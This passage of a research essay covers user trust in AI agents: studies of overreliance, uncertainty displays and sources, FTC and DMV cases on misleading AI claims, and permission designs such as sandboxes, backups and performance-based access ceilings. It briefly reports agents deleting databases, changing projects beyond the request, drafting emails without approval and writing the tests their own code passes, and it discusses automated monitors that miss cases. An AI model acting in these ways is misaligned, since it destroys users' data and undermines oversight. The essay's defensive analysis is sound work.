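Most of the students who regretted letting OpenClaw send an email thought the email was fine, so better information about the agent's writing would hardly have helped them. Better information could help users who misjudge what an agent can do, such as a programmer who lets an agent delete files because it excels at mathematics. Designers can inform these users while they work, and regulators can restrict what companies tell them beforehand.

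### Why one accurate score can still mislead

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces research on appropriate trust back to the 1980s. An influential 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See distinguished calibration, the match between a person's trust and a system's ability, from resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in ability. A user with good resolution trusts an agent more on tasks it does well than on tasks it does badly. A user can trust an agent the right amount on average and still have no resolution, for example by trusting it equally on every task.

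Suppose an agent tidies an archive by moving 800 files and deleting 200. Each harmful action costs the user $10. As in the earlier examples, a check costs $0.50 and catches 70% of harmful actions.

| Task | Actions | Harmful actions | Cost of checking them all | Loss the checks prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving files | 800 | 8 (1%) | $400 | $56 |
| Deleting files | 200 | 32 (16%) | $100 | $224 |
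| Both | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | $500 | $280 |

The agent's maker could truthfully say that the agent gets 96% of actions right. A user who knows only that figure should check nothing, because checking everything costs $500 and saves $280. A user who knows the accuracy for each task should check only the deletions, which costs $100 and saves $224. A more precise overall score wouldn't help the first user, who needs the accuracy for each task.

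The overall score also depends on the mix of tasks. Someone who uses the same agent for 1,000 deletions should expect about 160 harmful ones, four times as many as they would predict from the 96% figure.

Users could learn these differences from experience, but only if they find out when the agent was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time.

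Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the chatbot from the start and became warier only when they saw its mistakes. A programmer gets such feedback when a test fails, but may not learn for months that a deleted file mattered.

Even accurate beliefs may not change what people do. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which information about an expert system made people's confidence in it more accurate but had little effect on whether they took its advice.

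### Expressed uncertainty and confidence scores

Expressions of uncertainty in a model's answers can supply some of the missing information. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with an AI search tool that was wrong half the time. On questions the tool got wrong, people answered 33.0% correctly when none of its answers were hedged and 47.8% when some included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". On questions it got right, the figures were 88.5% and 90.2%. Hedging led people to follow fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

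Much of the gain may have come from general wariness. When the tool was wrong and didn't hedge, people who had seen it hedge elsewhere answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. Wariness works well with a tool that is wrong half the time, but it would mostly produce needless checks with an agent that makes one harmful mistake in 1,000 actions.

The hedges also lowered people's rated willingness to use the tool from 3.25 to 2.91, so a company whose model expresses more uncertainty may lose customers. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people who rate a model's answers during training often prefer confident-sounding ones, whether or not they are correct. Training on those ratings can teach a model to sound more confident than it should.

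More detailed displays of uncertainty don't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

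None of the uncertainty displays made participants more accurate. They got 65.7% of the questions right without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Shading individual words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was about as large for the model's wrong answers as for its right ones.

A different drawback of the diagram was that people who saw it opened the model's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They also ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. But the diagram's scores came from the same model as the answers, so people were replacing an outside check with the model's own assessment of its answers.

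A confidence score can also do harm when it is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (first posted in 2024), Li, Yang and colleagues asked people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI. Its accuracy was fixed at 70%, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%. Overstating confidence by ten points raised the rate at which people followed wrong advice from 28.2% to 41.3%. Understating it by ten points raised the rate at which they rejected right advice from 73.0% to 83.3%. The AI's help improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the scores were accurate, but by only about seven when they were inflated or deflated.

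Only 26% of the people who saw inflated scores recognised them as inflated. In a second experiment, participants learned about the miscalibration and saw how often the AI had been right, and 74% then recognised it. They followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, so their results did not improve significantly. People warned that a model is overconfident have a reason to trust it less, but they still don't know which of its answers to doubt.

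Users also disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

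The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They rated correct answers above wrong ones by almost the same margin, so a sign of high confidence could roughly offset people's ability to notice that an answer was wrong. Both effects were small. People only rated a screenshot, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with the answer.

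### Explanations, sources and pauses

Explanations are a popular remedy because they give people something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested them on 308 people, using factual questions that most people get wrong. A fictional assistant called Theta answered the questions, with or without an explanation and with or without links to three sources.

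| What came with the answer | People agreed with right answers | People agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with an answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone were more useful, because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. When the answer was wrong, people with sources spent about 30 seconds longer on the question, perhaps because some found that the source contradicted the answer.

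However, people opened a source on only about 28% of the questions that had sources and no explanation, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and users can't count on that in practice. For a file deletion, the equivalent of a source might be a list of the programs that still use the file. A link to that list would probably help the programmer more than a fluent paragraph about why the file looks unused.

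Some explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. A better model will presumably contradict itself less often, so users would lose a useful warning.

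Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked about 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and count the beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers tried adding a reminder to verify the advice, highlighting uncertain words, and giving the reasoning without the final answer.

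All three measures reduced reliance on bad advice in at least some conditions, but mostly by making people rely less on the AI overall. Leaving out the final answer made people think for themselves more often, but they took significantly longer. Only the plain reminder made people better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions.

That result is surprising because the word "Verify" beside every recommendation had no effect in Skitka's experiment. One possible reason is that Skitka's students saw the label on dozens of recommendations, while these participants saw the reminder four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent disclaimer.

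Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoid constant warnings by changing the display only when a user's trust is unusually high or low. Their participants answered 30 questions and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each one. Participants saw reasons why the AI's next answer might be right if their trust fell below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong if their trust rose above 8.

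In a test with a small language model, showing explanations selectively reduced the share of wrong answers that highly trusting users accepted from 56.4% to 42.4%, and the share of right answers that distrustful users rejected from 65.1% to 44.4%. These figures cover only cases where the user had first given a different answer, and each group had just 30 people. In a separate experiment, a compulsory ten-second pause also improved decisions when trust was high. Showing explanations all the time was less effective than showing them selectively, and it made doctors' diagnoses less accurate.

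The method needs information that real products rarely have. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which kept their trust tied to the AI's performance, and they had to report that trust each time. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interactions alone, but none was accurate enough to identify when it was high or low. A ten-second pause before each of 200 actions would also add 33 minutes, which would drive many users to auto-approve.

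### From answers to permissions

First-person hedges, accurate sources and displays that adapt to trust all reduced reliance on wrong answers without an equal drop in reliance on right ones. The reminder to verify did this on one of the two tasks where it was tested. The other methods either raised or lowered both kinds of reliance together or made no reliable difference.

But in all these experiments people judged answers, and none measured what people would let an agent do without asking first. If an agent running under auto-approve writes "I'm not sure, but these files look unused" and deletes them a second later, the user has no time to act on that doubt.

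The permission screen is a good place to show an agent's error rate, because users see it when they are deciding how much authority to grant. For instance, when a programmer is about to allow deletions, the agent could show that it wrongly deleted 16% of files in tests on similar projects. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a figure changes the choice. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, accuracy labels didn't detectably change how often people delegated, and complete information made them delegate more. Honest figures could therefore lead users to give an agent more authority, which would be good if the agent deserves it.

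The maker would also have to measure the error rate for each kind of action and measure it again whenever the model changed. This would cost more than publishing one benchmark score, and the results would look worse in an advertisement.

### What US law requires of a performance claim

American law doesn't require companies to publish such figures, but it does restrict the claims they make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company can therefore break the law by making a claim without good evidence, even if nobody has proved the claim false.

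The FTC applied this rule to DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

DoNotPay settled, and the final order, announced in February 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and to tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order allows the company to claim that its service performs like a real lawyer only if it has evidence to support the claim.

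The FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than a coin toss. The agency said the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing, but Workado marketed the tool for much broader use. Workado had used a score from one kind of work to promise accuracy on another, which can also happen with benchmark scores.

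The FTC's order against Workado, finalised in August 2025, lets the company make claims about how well its detection tools work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, email affected customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports for several years.

Both orders came from settlements, so no court decided whether the claims were deceptive, and the orders bind only the two companies that settled. They also came late, since someone who subscribed to DoNotPay in 2021 might not have received the notice until 2025. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reports that the FTC is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations.

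### Tesla's "Autopilot" in California

A product name can also be misleading. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's website said that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The case tested whether an accurate disclaimer is enough when the product's name suggests otherwise.

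An administrative judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The state's DMV adopted the finding in December 2025, but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing or face suspension of its sales licence. In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and that its licences would not be suspended.

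The threat got the name removed from the advertising, but the DMV did not have to determine whether drivers became more attentive. Surveys had linked the name to riskier beliefs about driving, but existing owners had had years to form habits that a new name would not undo.

The case took more than three years from accusation to decision. AI companies replace their models within months, so a similar case about a model's launch claims would probably end long after most users had switched to another model. It could still influence what the company said about later models.

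### The European duty on automation bias

The EU's AI Act deals with overreliance more directly. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postpone it to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It covers AI agents only in such uses or products, so an agent that ranks job applicants could fall under it, while one that tidies a programmer's files normally would not.

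Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about the bias only partly corrected it. The power to override or stop the system may matter more, but only if the overseer has time to use it, and the PocketOS deletion took just nine seconds.

### When a true claim is read too broadly

AI companies can reply that true claims help buyers choose. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes, a rule that stopped its maker from saying so would leave users with worse information and might keep them on the older, riskier model. American law also allows vague praise, known as puffery, because reasonable people don't take it as a statement of fact. Altman could defend his "PhD-level" remark about GPT-5 as an opinion about what talking to the model is like.

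The puffery defence has limits. "Robot lawyer" might sound like puffery, but the FTC treated it as a claim about performance because DoNotPay was selling legal help under that name. Similarly, a company would find it easier to defend "PhD-level" as a remark about conversation than as a description of a tool it sells for doctoral research.

True statements inform buyers less reliably when they cover several tasks at once. Suppose the maker of the agent in the two-task example advertises that the agent "gets 96% of file-management actions right". The figure is accurate, but a buyer who wants files deleted will reasonably assume it applies to deletions, where the true figure is 84%.

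Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, if reasonable consumers take two meanings from a claim and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. The agency also considers an advertisement's overall impression, which fine print may not correct. The 96% claim could therefore be deceptive even though the arithmetic is right, particularly if the advertisement shows the agent deleting files. The maker could fix it by giving both figures, 99% for moving files and 84% for deleting them.

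The FTC would find it harder to challenge an advertised GDPval score. If a company accurately reports a score of 74%, a reader who concludes that the model can safely run a payroll is inferring much more than the company claimed. The FTC would have a better case if the company also invited customers, in the same advertisement, to let the model run their payroll, because the score would then appear to support the invitation.

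Advertising rules would also have a limited effect on the permissions users grant if the claims have only a small effect. In the earlier illustration, an expert-level claim raised the share of people who chose auto-approve from 40% to 45%. A ban that removed this whole effect would return one user in 20 to a more cautious setting, but it wouldn't change the behavior of users who chose auto-approve because they were tired of prompts.

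For this reason, I think regulators would do more good by requiring separate results for each task than by restricting slogans. A user who no longer sees "PhD-level" still doesn't know which of the agent's actions to check. In the two-task example, the user can decide this from the error rate for deletions, and using that rate leaves them $124 better off.

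## Can permission design limit the harm from misplaced trust?

Error rates for each task only help users who read and act on them. Another approach is to restrict the agent's access so that a mistaken belief does less harm, without trying to change what users believe. For instance, an agent working in a disposable copy of the project can't delete the real invoices, however much the programmer trusts it.

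Beliefs don't stop mattering altogether, because someone still has to choose the limits and keep them in place.

| Design | What it does | How a user who overrates the agent can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The user decides just before the agent acts | Approves without reading |
| Standing rules | The user decides in advance which kinds of action to allow, refuse or be asked about | Allows too much |
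| Automated review | A second model decides | Turns it off |
| Narrow, expiring access | The agent gets only the permissions one task needs, and loses them afterwards | Grants extra permissions to save time later |
| Isolated environment | The agent works on a copy, or within fixed limits on files and network | Connects it to live accounts |
| Undo or backup | The user can restore what the agent changed | Never tests whether the backup works |

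Approval, standing rules and automated review work only if a person or a model judges the agent's actions correctly. Automated review spares users many prompts but misses some unwanted actions. Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% on a small set of 52 real cases. Narrow access, isolation and backups limit the loss when the judgment is wrong.

### What people did with rules they wrote themselves

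Standing rules seem like a sensible compromise because the user decides once, without time pressure, and software then applies the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested them in August 2026 on 113 US participants without software backgrounds.

Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant attempted 18 actions while sorting an inbox, arranging a trip to the airport and finishing the travel plans. Eleven actions were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, read the user's bank transactions, read their private messages and call the airport to confirm the flight.

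One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

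| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that gap was no longer reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

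The main reason is that people rarely used their rules to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act, and then they usually said yes. The assistant attempted 245 overreaching actions in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of those, which accounted for most of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

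The rules themselves did little harm. If the people who wrote them had answered each prompt as the first group did, this design would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same as requiring approval for each action. But they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group.

Yan didn't collect their reasons, so it is unclear why they approved so many. Part of the gap may be selection, because someone who had written "never" for deletions saw no prompts about deletions, which left the more permissive people to answer them. But even if every action settled by a rule counted as a refusal, the group would have approved 54%. Tiredness is an unlikely cause, since these people saw fewer prompts than the first group. They may have felt that their rules had already screened the actions, so whatever reached them was probably fine.

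Their choice of "ask" is easier to understand, because "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride and "allow" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. But 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where both of the assistant's actions overreached. Defaulting to "never" for that category alone would have raised the share of overreach blocked from 40% to 54% without blocking anything the job required, though people writing rules in advance couldn't have known that.

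The experiment compares whole designs. The groups differed in when they made decisions, how broad each decision was and how many prompts they saw, so the result doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. More than half of the rule-writing group were also recruited later, for that group alone. Without those people, the gap was 25.0 points, but only 16 rule-writers remained.

Overreach isn't always harmful. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, and 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed the call to the airport. The 20-point gap therefore probably overstates the loss of protection. Access to private messages is more worrying, and 17 of the 23 rule-writers who saw that prompt allowed it. No real messages or money were involved, though, and people might guard their own more carefully.

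### What existing permission systems lack

A better system would save users effort without leaving important decisions to a tired person or an unpredictable model. In a July 2026 survey, Michael and Roesner checked 21 proposed systems for three features: low user effort, formally precise rules, and deterministic enforcement, meaning that ordinary code or the user, rather than an AI, decides each case. Every proposal had at least one feature, but none fully achieved all three. Five combined low effort with deterministic enforcement, and two combined low effort with formal rules.

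Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. A user who has trusted an agent too much and discovers its weakness halfway through a job needs to be able to revoke its access then.

The five commercial agents were better at letting people change permissions, but they tended to offer a choice between frequent prompts and automated review that users could barely see or control. In ChatGPT's agent mode, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the setting for drafts was "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, the researchers couldn't withdraw an agent's access to a folder from within the app, and old sessions kept that access when reopened. They tested the products in May and June 2026, so some of this may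 have changed.

### One coding job with two levels of access

Suppose the programmer maintains an online shop and asks an agent to speed up a slow page that lists customers' orders. The job involves changing the code and the structure of the orders database.

With full access, the agent works on the live database through the programmer's own login, which also gives access to the backups. With limited access, the agent can read the live database but not change it. It tests its changes on a separate database, and the programmer applies the finished version. A nightly backup goes to an account the agent can't reach.

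| Possible loss | Full access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes live orders | Possible, and permanent if it also deletes the backups | The agent can't do this |
| A faulty change damages live orders | Possible as soon as the agent makes it | Possible if the programmer misses the fault; orders since the last backup may be lost |
| The agent ruins the test data | No separate test data to ruin | Possible, but the programmer can make a new copy |
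| The agent sends customers' addresses to an outside service | Possible | Still possible if the agent has network access |
| The new page shows wrong order totals | Possible | Possible if the tests miss it |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one such job in 200 damages the live orders. If full access makes the loss permanent and it costs $50,000, the average loss is $250 per job. Under limited access, assume pessimistically that the programmer catches none of the faulty changes. Restoring the backup loses up to a day's orders, say $500, so the average loss is $2.50 per job.

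A programmer who had read that an agent was "PhD-level" might put the chance of damage at one in 10,000. With full access, they would expect to lose $5 per job on average but would actually lose $250. Limiting access would reduce the expected loss to five cents and the actual loss to $2.50, a hundredth as much, even though the programmer's estimate of the risk would be just as wrong.

Read-only access doesn't stop an agent from passing on the customers' addresses, and a backup can't undo the leak. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that an isolated agent with network access can still leak any data it can read. In *Beyond permission prompts*, the company therefore recommends limits on both files and network connections. For this job, the programmer could replace the real customers in the test database with invented ones and remove the agent's access to the live database.

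Backups also restore less than people tend to expect. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for undoing an action completely. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Restoring can also destroy work. When they restored a saved file after a second person had edited it, that person's edits disappeared. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

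According to *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, the ability to reverse effects outside the computer, such as payments, is the rarest form of recovery but also the most important.

### What tight limits cost

If a programmer paid $60 an hour takes three hours to create the test database and the separate backup account, the setup costs $180, which the shop recovers on the first job. On a hobby site where losing everything would cost $2,000, full access risks an average of only $10 per job, so the limits would take at least 18 jobs to pay for themselves. If the programmer also spends ten minutes applying each finished change, that adds $10 per job and the limits never recover their cost.

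Users who overrate an agent will be the least inclined to build the limits that would protect them. The programmer who puts the chance of damage at one in 10,000 expects limited access to save about $5 per job, so three hours of preparation don't seem worthwhile, even for the shop. I think this reluctance is the best argument for making the limits a default, so that users start with separate test data and have to choose to connect the agent to the live system. Replit promised such a default after its agent deleted Lemkin's database.

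Anthropic calls isolation safe but laborious, because each new capability has to be set up and any task that needs outside access breaks the isolation. Being more selective about when to request permission does not necessarily reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack and applied a policy that prompts users based on whether an action can be undone and whether it might leak data. It would have prompted users 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before every change.

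Limits can also make people feel safer than they are. Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported high control, including the group that blocked the least. Claude Code's rewind feature undoes the agent's edits, but according to Anthropic's manual, it doesn't restore files changed by shell commands. If the agent deleted the invoices with a shell command while tidying the old project, rewinding wouldn't bring them back. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not its file tools, which run directly on the user's computer.

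Even enforced permissions can be too broad. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed.

A more serious objection is that tight limits waste a capable agent. If users already give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, as Anthropic argues, more restrictions will widen the gap. The objection holds for limits that add approval prompts and for jobs that can't be done on a copy. When the shop's site is down and losing $1,000 in sales an hour, waiting for the programmer to wake up and apply a fix may cost more than any damage the agent is likely to do.

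But limiting what an agent can reach often lets it work with fewer interruptions, since an agent that can only damage a test database doesn't need to ask before each command. For the outage, the programmer could arrange for the agent to have write access to one part of the system for half an hour. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national security agencies recommend such temporary credentials for high-impact actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that when one agent hands part of a job to another, the second agent receive only the access its part requires.

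The six agencies go further and say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That limit may suit the government bodies and critical infrastructure they were writing for, but it seems too strict for the online shop, because it would rule out the job even with a test database and good backups.

### Widening access on a record of results

The agencies also recommend giving an agent little access at first, widening it as evaluations go well and rolling it back after failures. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a system that does this separately for each skill. An agent gains autonomy in a skill only when it has performed well and a person has authorised the change, and it loses autonomy automatically when the quality of its work drops. This suits agents that are better at some skills than others, because even a perfect record of moving files doesn't give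 an agent more autonomy to delete them.

A record from the user's own work is better evidence than a benchmark score, but it justifies more access only slowly. If an agent makes 300 varied deletions and none is harmful, the programmer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its deletions are harmful. Under the earlier checking rule, the programmer can then stop checking deletions that could cost up to about $71. Raising that limit to $714 would take about 3,000 deletions with no harmful ones, and a single harmful deletion would increase the number needed. The record also leaves out any mistakes the programmer hasn't noticed.

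The record should consist of results, not the user's past approvals. Wu and colleagues built a system that predicts which permissions a person would grant from their earlier choices, which would save many prompts. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Software that learned from such approvals would keep granting permissions the user had not properly considered.

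An agent's past results also go out of date. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, list changes that should prompt a review of an agent's permissions, including a new model, tool or stage of the task. If an agent with a good record of testing code starts publishing it, its mistakes reach customers even though the agent itself hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds changes in the agent's surroundings, such as the failure of a security control.

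Zhang and Zhang argue that an agent with a good record should get more access, but only up to a ceiling that the user sets in advance and that stays fixed however well the agent performs. One reason is that agents often produce the evidence of their own performance, as when a coding agent writes the tests that its code then passes. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling, however much it changes, if a monitor outside its control correctly checks every action. The proof does not show that the actions below the ceiling are ones the user wants.

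A ceiling also makes sense because no realistic record could justify leaving a $50,000 transfer unchecked. For the online shop, a sensible ceiling would let the agent write to the live orders once it had a long record, but never delete the backups.
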